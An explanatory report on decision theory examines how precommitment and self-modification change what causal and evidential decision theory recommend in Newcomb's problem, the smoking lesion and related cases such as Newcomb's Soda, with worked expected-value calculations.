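# Precommitment and self-modification in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

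## The two problems and the two standard theories

Precommitment is a step someone takes now to fix what they will do later, whatever they then prefer. Examples include signing a contract with a penalty clause and handing the car keys to a friend before a party. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, also considers a stranger form called self-modification. In self-modification, an agent changes its own decision procedure, the method by which it turns beliefs and aims into acts, without relying on an outside lock or contract. Much of the philosophical discussion of both uses two thought experiments, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The two have the same payoffs and, as usually drawn, the same causal structure, and a good part of the dispute is about whether they are still alike for someone who can act early.

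### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised his problem in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time in the past has already put the million in box B if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain.

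The order of events matters. First, the predictor gathers the information on which the prediction will rest. This report calls that moment the examination. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans the chooser's brain the night before, without the chooser's knowledge. The prediction comes next, then the filling of the box, and finally the choice.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
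|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more in each column. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better however the things outside the agent's influence turn out, and in this sense two-boxing dominates. The textbook illustrates this with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend signals "both" whether box B is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without seeing the signal, or even having the friend.

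The track record favors one-boxing. About ninety-nine of every hundred people who one-box get the million, so one-boxers average $990,000. Of every hundred who two-box, about one gets $1,001,000 and the other ninety-nine get $1,000 each, for an average of $11,000. Two-boxers accept these figures but usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

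### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, as the link between smoking and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies promoted the alternative explanation that a genetic disposition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. This explanation was false, but it makes a useful decision problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Brian Skyrms with the version in which the hidden factor is a lesion.

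In this imaginary world smoking does no harm. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and that also gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who is wondering whether to smoke can neither observe the lesion directly nor do anything about it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her, whether or not she dies soon, and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. (These are units of utility, a measure of how much she values an outcome. In Newcomb's problem dollars play the same role.)

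| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Smoke | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers are those of the first table, and smoking dominates just as two-boxing did.

When Yudkowsky and Soares formalize the case, they assume that every smoker has the lesion and nobody who refrains has it. Smokers then get cancer 99% of the time and average 11,000, while people who refrain get it 1% of the time and average 990,000. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, retells the problem with chewing gum and throat abscesses because readers can find it hard to forget that real cigarettes kill.

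### What each theory recommends

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that says to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being done. The agent supposes that she has learned she will do the act, asks how likely each outcome then is, and weights the outcomes accordingly:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the utility of o, and P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the letter V for this quantity, which they thought of as the act's news value.

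Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The formula differs in one place:

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o)

The expression do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the agent intervenes to make the act happen. This changes the probabilities only of things causally downstream of the act.

For Newcomb's problem the evidential sums reproduce the averages from the track record:

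V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. It would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor were far less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing has the higher value whenever r exceeds 0.5005.

To run the causal sums, write p for the agent's probability that box B is full. Her act has no influence on that, so p is the same in both lines:

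U(one-box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the value of p, though p affects how much the agent expects to win. An agent who knows that she follows CDT and that the predictor is good should think the opaque box is probably empty, and put p at about 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one, so she sees no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

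If smoking and the lesion are perfectly correlated, the earlier EDT calculation also applies to the lesion case. V(refrain) is 990,000 and V(smoke) is 11,000, so EDT recommends refraining. It still does so when the correlation is much weaker. Suppose that a smoker has the lesion with probability s and a person who refrains has it with probability t. V(refrain) then exceeds V(smoke) by 980,000 × (s − t) − 1,000, which is positive when s exceeds t by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

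For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that she has the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.01q + 0.99(1 − q), whether or not she smokes. If q is one half, refraining is worth 500,000 and smoking is worth 501,000. Smoking is worth 1,000 more for every value of q, so CDT recommends smoking.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box (990,000 against 11,000) | Refrain (990,000 against 11,000) |
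| CDT | Two-box (ahead by 1,000) | Smoke (ahead by 1,000) |

CDT has other formulations. The entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*, traces one to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker replaced the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of a subjunctive conditional: if the agent were to one-box, the prediction would have been such-and-such. Lewis and Skyrms did without conditionals. They listed the ways the world might be in the respects that the agent cannot influence, computed the value of the act under each, and averaged:

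U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(K & a)

Each K is one such way the world could be. Two matter in Newcomb's problem, box full and box empty, and the formula reduces to the sums with p. These versions give the same answers in both problems discussed here, though they can differ in unusual cases.

The evidential verdict on smoking is less secure than the table suggests. Defenders of EDT point out, in what is known as the tickle defense, that a lesion which works by making people want to smoke should produce a noticeable craving. An agent who has noted whether she has the craving already has all the evidence about the lesion that her act could give her. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT permits her to smoke. A drawback of the defense is that the same reasoning yields two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares block the defense in their formal version by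 leaving the agent ignorant of her own desires, but they concede that the result is so contrived that they would like philosophers to drop the example. It is still a clear case of an act that is correlated with an outcome but does not influence it, which is enough for the comparison with Newcomb's problem.

### Common causes and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to her act, and another runs from her predisposition to the prediction. Her predisposition is whatever the predictor examines, such as her habits of thought or her theory of choice, as it stands at the time of the examination. A third arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

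In the graph for the smoking lesion problem, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, but none runs from smoking to cancer. Smoking and cancer together determine the payoff.

In both graphs, the act and the thing the agent cares about most are correlated because they have a common cause, an earlier factor that produces both. Replacing "predisposition" with "lesion", "prediction" with "cancer" and "two-box" with "smoke" turns the Newcomb graph into the lesion graph. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the problems have the same structure, though Nozick had already asked what difference between such cases could justify treating them differently.

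Smoking is good evidence of the lesion if one only observes who smokes, but it is no evidence if an experimenter assigns people to smoke by tossing a coin. The experimenter's assignment is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves that variable's causes unchanged. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow leading into the variable and keeps every arrow leading out of it. According to CDT, the agent should treat her own act as an intervention.

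The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Models* describes a case with weaker correlations than the smoking lesion. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. When she has it, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. When she does not, both probabilities are 0.1. She cannot feel the deficiency and notices no craving. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20. The conditional probability of a migraine is about 0.65 if she eats a banana and about 0.12 if she does not. Under EDT, eating the banana is therefore worth about −12 and going without about −2.4, so she should go without. If she treats eating as an intervention, the probability of the deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether or not she eats. Eating the banana is then worth −4.2 and going without −5.2, so she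 should eat it.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between the two camps comes down to whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Their argument has some merit. If Cheryl is sure that she is intervening, she should no longer believe that the deficiency affects whether she eats the banana. The correlation then disappears from her own beliefs, and she should make the same choice under EDT and CDT.

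### Acts, procedures and circumstances

So far the agent has only had to choose an act at the moment of decision. An agent who learns of the problem earlier can still do that, but she can first change what will produce the act, either a disposition that bears on this one choice or her whole decision procedure. She can also change the circumstances in which she will choose, such as the options open to her or the penalties attached to them.

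These are separate objects of evaluation, though they are easy to confuse because a change in any one of them can lead to the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cultivating a disposition to one-box from the act of one-boxing that the disposition later prompts, and a theory can imply that one is rational without implying that the other is.

A contract changes the agent's payoffs but not her decision procedure. Suppose she signs an enforceable agreement to pay a neighbor $2,000 if she ever takes box A. Two-boxing then leaves her $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, whatever box B contains, so CDT now tells her to take only box B. A similar contract, with a penalty of 2,000 for smoking, would get a causal decision theorist to give up cigarettes.

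An agent can precommit by resolve alone, without another person's help. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved, or engineered, a capacity for sticking to diets, so that once they make a resolution, they carry it out with no chance to reconsider. For such a person, resolving to take only box B has the same effect as pressing a button that locks in the choice. Most human resolutions don't bind in this way. If the agent can think again in front of the boxes, she will find the $1,000 still there and the causal argument for taking it as good as ever. A resolution counts as precommitment only if it still holds at that point. If it does, it is already a small piece of self-modification, because her usual way of deciding no longer settles what she does on this one occasion.

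Rewriting the decision procedure goes further. The agent stops choosing the act with the highest U and adopts another rule, which might be EDT or one nobody has named yet. When she reaches the boxes, she faces no penalty for taking both, and nothing physically prevents her from doing so. She deliberates freely and takes one box because the new rule favors it. Unless she has written the rule narrowly, it will also govern other decisions, so she has to consider how she would act under it in those cases.

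She can sign, resolve or rewrite herself so as to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and she can do the same so as not to smoke in the smoking lesion. Each of these is an act she performs at a particular time, with its own causes and effects, and CDT judges it by those effects, as it judges any other act. Which of these acts can affect whether the million is in the box, and which can affect whether she gets cancer?

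## Committing to one box before the predictor looks

Suppose the agent hears about the boxes a week before her examination. The scan can detect any changes she makes to herself in that week. If she signs the contract with her neighbor, or changes her decision procedure so that she will take only box B, the predictor will foresee that she will take only box B and put the million in it. On the causal graph, her act is upstream of her predisposition, and therefore of the prediction and the contents of the box, so the million is among the effects CDT uses to evaluate her act.

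A causal decision theorist might still hesitate, because the dominance argument seems to apply here too.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, then take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Stay uncommitted, then take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Staying uncommitted is $1,000 better in each column, but dominance settles a choice only when the choice of row doesn't influence the column. If dominance always applied, no homeowner should buy a lock, since a lock costs money whether or not a burglar gets in. A week before the agent faces the boxes, her choice still influences the column, so she has to work out the expected values. Dominance applies once she is standing in front of the boxes, because that influence is gone.

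In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it "uncontroversial" that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. While teaching the problem to undergraduates, Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. This is a causal argument, and a good one for anyone who can still commit before the prediction.

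### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gained the information used to make the prediction, and the second is everything after that. An agent in the first stage can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess advises her to commit to one-boxing. An agent who reaches the second stage uncommitted should take both boxes.

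Burgess treats Newcomb's problem as a common cause problem, as in the previous section's graphs. The agent can change the common cause only in the first stage. In the second stage, the argument for two-boxing depends on which evidence she may use. The $990,000 average for one-boxers is what she should expect given evidence she would have only if she took one box, and the $11,000 average for two-boxers is what she should expect given evidence she would have only if she took both. She has neither piece of evidence while she is deliberating, and on whatever evidence she does have, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff.

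So an agent in the first stage, before the predictor looks, has a reason to commit to an act that she will have no reason to perform when the time comes. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, finds the same oddity in the toxin puzzle, where a rich eccentric pays people for intending to drink a mild poison, whether or not they drink it.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a facility where participants first pass through an examination room. The predictor then makes the prediction and fills the boxes. After that, the participants enter a deliberation room, where they can think for as long as they like. Neal regards this time to think as crucial, because thinking done before the boxes are ready might influence the prediction, and then EDT and CDT need not disagree.

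For some commitments, it matters whether the deadline is the predictor's scan of the agent or the prediction itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an offer that binds an agent to take one box and goes into effect before the predictor makes her prediction. By Burgess's criterion, that could be too late. If the predictor scans the agent on Monday and works out her prediction from the scan on Wednesday, a contract that the agent first hears of and signs on Tuesday can't affect the prediction if nothing in Monday's scan pointed to it.

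The first stage can also end very early. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a demon who predicts the agent's choice from her DNA, observed at birth. CDT then recommends two-boxing at every point in her life, because she could never have committed in time.

### What the commitment is worth

Write x for the money in the clear box, z for the money that may be in the opaque box, and c for the cost of the commitment. The cost might be a lawyer's fee, or the harm that a new decision procedure would do in other parts of her life. If she commits, she will take only box B. If she doesn't, she will still be following CDT when she reaches the boxes, and she can foresee that she will take both. The causal expected values are:

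U(commit) = P(full | do(commit)) × z − c

U(don't commit) = P(full | do(don't commit)) × z + x

The difference between the two probabilities is the effect on the prediction, Δ, since the box is full exactly when the predictor expects one-boxing. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

U(commit) − U(don't commit) = Δz − x − c

and committing pays when Δz is greater than x + c.

In the standard case, x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000. If the predictor judges people who have committed as accurately as it judges everyone else, the box will be full with probability 0.99 if she commits and 0.01 if she doesn't, so Δ is 0.98. She gets $990,000 on average if she commits and $11,000 if she doesn't. The commitment is therefore worth $979,000 before costs, and a causal decision theorist should accept any price below that.

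These figures match EDT's figures for the acts themselves, but the probabilities behind them mean something different. In the evidential calculation, 0.99 was the share of one-boxers who had found the million. Here it is the chance that the box would be full if she *made* herself a one-boxer. The predictor's track record establishes the first number, but it supports the second only if the predictor bases its prediction on something that her commitment would change.

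If the predictor takes the commitment into account, and is right with probability r about committed and uncommitted people alike, then committing raises the probability that the opaque box is full by Δ = 2r − 1. A free commitment increases the expected payoff once r exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold at which EDT begins to favor one-boxing. At r = 0.6 it is worth $199,000. An agent who follows EDT would pay nothing for it, though, because she is going to take one box anyway and the predictor can tell.

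The calculation also assumes that she knows which problem is coming. If she only thinks there is some chance of it, the benefit shrinks in proportion, so with a one-in-a-million chance the commitment is worth about 98 cents. Schwarz raises a less obvious difficulty, using a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but this demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the *original* problem, and puts in the million only if she would have taken both. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but those committed to one-boxing in the original problem probably leave with $1,000, while those without that commitment probably leave with $1,001,000.

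With the standard figures, having the commitment loses her $980,000 on average if she meets the second demon and gains her $979,000 if she meets the first. If she thinks the two equally likely, she should decline the commitment even if it is free. Wording it narrowly doesn't help, because the second demon is looking for that narrow disposition. Schwarz sees no reason to think one demon more far-fetched than the other. A reader replied under the post that everyday life contains plenty of cases of the first sort and hardly any of the second, since people regularly trust those they judge trustworthy. That seems right about everyday life. Someone who commits without knowing which demon she will meet needs the first sort to be more common, but someone who already knows she will face Newcomb's predictor can mostly ignore how common each sort is.

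### The decision theory as a cause

The graph in the previous section had a single node for the agent's predisposition. Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, splits that node up. D is the decision theory the agent follows, and G covers everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. Both have arrows to the prediction and to the act, but there is still no arrow from the act to the prediction. A further variable, M, holds the agent's beliefs about the situation.

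Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. Her winnings are then

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

To say which theory does better, Sjölander needs a measure that applies to all of them, and adopts the point of view of a policy-maker. If an official could get everybody in a population to follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education, which one would give the highest average utility? Under CDT everyone takes both boxes and collects x, plus z whenever the predictor has wrongly expected one-boxing. Under EDT everyone takes one box, forgoes x, and collects z whenever the predictor has got it right. CDT's average minus EDT's is

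E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − Δz

where Δ is the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability when everyone follows EDT. CDT beats EDT exactly when Δ is below x/z, which with the usual sums is 0.001. If the decision theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT wins by $999,000 a head. If it has no effect, Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000.

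This is the reverse of the condition for a worthwhile commitment, with c set to zero. Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT when a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The theorem doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because there D also affects the payoff through the prediction.

Sjölander's comparison rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the agents' beliefs are correct. Those who follow CDT know the true average effect of each act, and those who follow EDT know how people who perform each act fare on average. EDT's averages have to come from the actual, mixed population, because a population of only one-boxers would have no two-boxers to average over. The second assumption is that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. This requires the rate at which it predicts two-boxing for actual two-boxers to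 exceed the rate for one-boxers by more than x/z.

EDT tells an agent to take one box when the *observed* gap between two-boxers and one-boxers exceeds 0.001, but getting people to adopt EDT makes them richer only when the theory's *causal* effect exceeds that same cutoff. A predictor who bases predictions entirely on education might produce an observed gap of 0.98 and a causal effect of zero. Everyone who adopted EDT would then take one box and end up $1,000 poorer.

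The result extends beyond these two theories if we assume that any two theories which prescribe the same act for everyone also lead to the same chance of a two-boxing prediction. Followers of any theory that always prescribes one-boxing then earn what followers of EDT earn, and followers of any theory that always prescribes two-boxing earn what followers of CDT earn. The policy-maker therefore only has to choose between one-boxers and two-boxers.

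A convinced two-boxer can accept all of this. The measure helps decide what to teach people before they meet a predictor, but it doesn't settle what someone should do once she can no longer affect what is in the boxes. It is also an average, and an agent deciding whether to change herself needs to know the effect in her own case, which may be smaller if she is unusually hard to predict. She may also have to pay for the change, whereas the official's reform is free.

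### Commitments that might not hold

Participants in Neal's facility may have decided before they arrive, but they have not yet committed themselves, because they can still reconsider. Schwarz treats committing as turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box, without deciding anything. The only fact about the agent's later conduct that affects the calculation is how likely she is to take only box B.

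Let q be the probability that the commitment holds. If it breaks, she takes both boxes. She now gives up the $1,000 only when it holds, so committing pays when

Δz > qx + c

where Δ is the effect that this particular, imperfect commitment has on the prediction. Taken by itself, a lower q makes the right-hand side smaller, so weakness looks like an advantage. Whether it is one depends on what the predictor can see. The table gives the value of a free commitment against three predictors, each of whom goes wrong 1% of the time.

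| What the predictor can tell | Value if q = 0.9 | Value if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| That she has committed, but not that the commitment is weak | $979,100 | $979,600 |
| Whether the commitment will hold on the day | $881,100 | $391,600 |
| Only q itself, from which the predictor expects the likelier act | $979,100 | −$400 |

The first predictor is gullible, so a commitment certain to fail would do best. Against the second, the commitment is worth q times $979,000, so even an unreliable one is worth having if it is cheap. A commitment that costs $100,000 needs to hold with a probability of a little over 0.10 to be worthwhile. The third predictor switches its prediction abruptly as q rises. When q is 0.4, it still expects two-boxing, as it would without the commitment, so committing only makes her leave $1,000 behind four times in ten.

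Neal gives an example of this third kind. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, using an unpredictable random device. A predictor who can tell the groups apart perfectly and predicts each group's likelier act will be right 80% of the time. Participants in the first group always find the million and sometimes get the extra $1,000, so they average $1,000,200, which is $200 more than a strict one-boxer would get from the same predictor. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that anyone who randomizes finds the box empty, a restriction that Neal considers unmotivated. Neal also mentions a gentler rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of taking one box. Under that rule, it is best to commit fully to one box, because each additional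 percentage point of one-boxing is worth $10,000 on average and costs $10.

Sjölander treats such mixtures in general. Write f(q) for the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing from an agent who will one-box with probability q. Her expected winnings are

z × f(q) + (1 − q) × x

and making the commitment a little firmer pays wherever the slope of f is greater than x/z. If the slope is greater everywhere, she should commit completely, and if it is smaller everywhere, she should not commit at all. In between, some mixture may be best, though there is not always much to gain from it. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing with probability (1 − q)². The ideal commitment then fails once in 2,000 times, and it beats a perfectly firm one by 25 cents.

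The risk is that the predictor foresees that the agent will break her commitment. Suppose she spends $500 on a course in willpower and sincerely resolves to take only box B. The predictor scans her the next day and detects the resolution, but also sees that in front of the boxes she will go through the causal argument again, find nothing wrong with it, and take both. The chance that box B is full stays at 0.01, so she averages $10,500 instead of the $11,000 she would have averaged without the course. If she sticks to her resolution despite the prediction, she averages only $9,500.

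A causal decision theorist is always tempted to end up in this position. She would most like a commitment that convinces the predictor and then lapses, because it would be worth $980,000 to her, while a firm one is worth $979,000. But leaving herself a way out risks nearly the whole sum for an extra $1,000. If the predictor has more than about one chance in 980 of discovering the way out, she does better to make the commitment firm.

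### What the predictor has to detect

The predictor only needs to observe something that the commitment changes. It need not find the contract or even know that people make such commitments. Sjölander suggests that it could read eye movements, body language and neural activity, which an agent's decision theory might affect. Even if the contract is locked in a notary's safe, a brain scan could detect its effect on the agent, because she remembers signing it and expects to pay the penalty if she takes box A.

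There is some reason to think that a good predictor would detect a change of decision procedure. Neal presumes that, in a population that includes both one-boxers and two-boxers, much of the predictor's skill will come from predicting which method of deciding each participant will use. However, the predictor may do this only implicitly, from facts that correlate with a method but don't depend on it. In that case, changing the method does not change the prediction.

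Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor, Cassandra, seems to work like this. She interviews contestants beforehand and is right 99% of the time. One contestant reports that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she was. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that this isn't a proper Newcomb problem, since the student knows how her colleagues choose and could have worked out that the box was empty. The objection is fair, but the story still works as a test of commitments. If the student had privately committed to one-boxing the week before, Cassandra would have asked the same question, heard the same answer and left the box empty. The student would have gone home with nothing instead of $1,000, because her commitment, though early enough and perfectly firm, would have had a Δ of zero.

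Even a small chance of a brain scan can make committing worthwhile. Suppose Cassandra scans one contestant in 500, chosen at random, predicts that contestant's choice with 99% accuracy, and judges the rest by occupation. Committing then raises the student's chance of the million by 0.98/500, or 0.00196. That increase is worth $1,960 to her, and she gives up $1,000, so she gains $960 on average if committing is free.

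If most people outside philosophy take one box and Cassandra knows it, the student facing the original Cassandra could have done better by leaving graduate school before the interview, answering the question truthfully, and taking both boxes.

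## Why committing not to smoke does nothing

The student's commitment would have been useless because Cassandra's prediction depended on something else. A commitment not to smoke is useless for much the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering an agent who follows CDT two binding commitments: to take only box B in Newcomb's problem, starting before the prediction, and to refuse cigarettes in the smoking lesion problem, starting before the cancer has spread. They expect her to eagerly accept the first and reject the second. Committing to one box makes her much more likely to get the million, but committing not to smoke does not make her any more likely to survive.

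Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she has the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 0.5, whether or not she signs. Because she follows CDT, she will smoke if she doesn't sign. Committing to refrain is therefore worth 500,000 and staying uncommitted 501,000, the same as refraining and smoking. Whatever the probability that she has the lesion, by committing she loses the 1,000 she would have got from smoking, plus any fee. In Newcomb's problem, committing was worthwhile when Δz was greater than x + c. Here the quantity corresponding to Δ is zero, so committing would not be worthwhile however much she valued her life.

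Committing before the lesion forms would not help either, unless signing affected whether it forms. If she signs at twenty and any lesion would form at forty, she has still given up 1,000 for nothing.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) uses a distinction that makes the difference between the offers easy to see. It divides the state of the world into factors the act can influence, C, and factors it can't, K, as in Lewis and Skyrms's formula for CDT. EDT treats the act as evidence about K, and CDT does not. The contents of box B belong to K when the act is taking the boxes, but they belong to C when the act is a commitment made before the examination, so CDT counts the million among the commitment's effects. The lesion belongs to K whether she is deciding to sign or to smoke.

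### Gum that protects the throat

In Yudkowsky's version with chewing gum, a commitment to abstain does actual harm. A gene called CGTA makes people vulnerable to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing helps, because it kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. An imaginary study reports these death rates:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
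| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

Someone who commits to avoiding gum raises her risk of death by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't. If she has a 50% chance of having the gene, her overall risk rises from 48.5% to 55%.

A causal decision theorist might even pay for the opposite commitment, to chew gum, if she expected to forget it or get tired of it. Like an alarm to take medicine, the commitment would help only by getting her to chew, and she would benefit just as much if she chewed without it. Committing to one box, by contrast, helps her by influencing the prediction, and later leaving the $1,000 behind does her no good.

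EDT's recommendation depends on how many chewers and abstainers have the gene, as well as on the study's table. If nine in ten chewers and one in ten abstainers have it, about 81% of chewers die, compared with about 20% of abstainers. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, even though gum lowers the risk for people with or without the gene. Should someone who follows EDT also sign an agreement to abstain?

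### When signing is evidence

Under EDT, the value of signing depends on what signing indicates about whether the signer has the lesion. Take a smoker in the lesion problem who will go on smoking unless she binds herself to stop. Let t be the probability that she has the lesion if she signs, and s the probability that she has it if she doesn't. The evidential value of signing exceeds that of not signing by 980,000 × (s − t) − 1,000, the same formula as for refraining itself. Suppose that half of those who decline such agreements have the lesion, but only 40% of those who sign do. EDT then values the agreement at 97,000, although signing doesn't prevent cancer. If the lesion is equally common in both groups, signing loses her 1,000, as it does under CDT.

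Causal graphs help show which of these situations she is in. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern draws the agent's intervention as a separate variable, with an arrow into smoking and no arrow from the gene, which plays the lesion's role. If nothing connected with the lesion led her to commit early, for example if she signed because a coin landed heads, her commitment works the same way and is no evidence about the lesion. But if the lesion already makes its carriers reluctant to give up cigarettes, there is an arrow from the lesion to the signature, and signing is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion.

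A neighbor who sees that she never smokes may conclude that she probably doesn't have the lesion. If the neighbor then learns that a coin toss led her to sign an agreement not to smoke, her not smoking becomes much weaker evidence that she is free of the lesion, because the agreement explains it.

Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Paying 97,000 for an agreement that only brings good news looks like an example. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor test of the charge, since other theories recommend taking one box without managing the news. In the case they offer instead, John's captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him, and he sees a red light, which is nine times as likely if they will torture him. He can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors will erase his memory between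 the two rounds, so he can't tell which round he is in, and he is sure that he decides the same way each time he sees red. Paying makes a red light less informative and so less alarming, but doesn't change whether he will be tortured. EDT still recommends paying. The calculation relies on a disputed view of what John can learn from the light, so his case is less clear-cut than the smoker's.

If her choice of commitment is no evidence about the lesion, EDT recommends committing in advance to smoke, because that is worth 501,000 and committing to refrain is worth 500,000. It recommends this even though, if she is still free to choose on the day and her act is still evidence, it will recommend refraining.

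### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky built a problem around this reversal. Subjects in a double-blind trial drink one of two sodas, assigned pseudo-randomly in equal numbers, and then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream and the Vanilla Soda a strong desire for vanilla, but the subjects can't detect these desires by introspection. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

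In front of the ice cream, EDT values the two flavors as follows:

V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

A commitment made before she drinks is no evidence about which soda she will get, so her chance of the million is 0.5 whichever flavor she commits to. Committing to vanilla therefore has an expected value of $501,000, and committing to chocolate has an expected value of $500,000.

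| | Before the soda | In front of the ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Commit to vanilla (ahead by $1,000) | Choose chocolate (ahead by $799,000) |
| CDT | Commit to vanilla (ahead by $1,000) | Choose vanilla (ahead by $1,000) |

Before drinking, someone who follows EDT would pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. If she could undo that commitment after drinking, and she took her own choice to be as informative as the earlier subjects' choices, she would pay up to $799,000 to do so. CDT recommends vanilla at both times, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to bind herself. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the causal decision theorist plans one choice and then prefers another, while the evidential decision theorist prefers to take one box throughout.

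An evidential decision theorist could reply that the same choice provides different evidence depending on when it is made. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfying, because a subject who eats vanilla gets the same amount of money whether she committed to it in advance or chose it at the last second.

The forum essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends EDT by distinguishing two ways the earlier subjects might have chosen. If they chose on the spot and only the new subject can commit, their record is not evidence about her commitment, and the essay accepts that EDT would recommend committing to vanilla. If they had all made firm commitments and the 90% figures still held, a commitment to vanilla would be bad news. EDT would then favor chocolate both before and after the soda, which would remove the inconsistency.

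But this defense works only for a different experiment, because it is hard to see how the 90% figures could hold if subjects had committed firmly before drinking. They would eat the flavor they had committed to, whichever soda the algorithm gave them, so about half of those eating each flavor would have drunk each soda. A 90% match would take a remarkable coincidence or an assignment that responded to the commitments. If the assignment did respond, committing to chocolate could help bring about the million, and CDT would recommend it too. One reader commented under the essay that if many subjects held to a decision theory they had adopted before the trial, the soda would no longer predict their choices.

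Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, using 90% for every correlation. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also settled on vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Two of these three saw no conflict between their answers, and the third felt the answers were somehow inconsistent but stuck to them.

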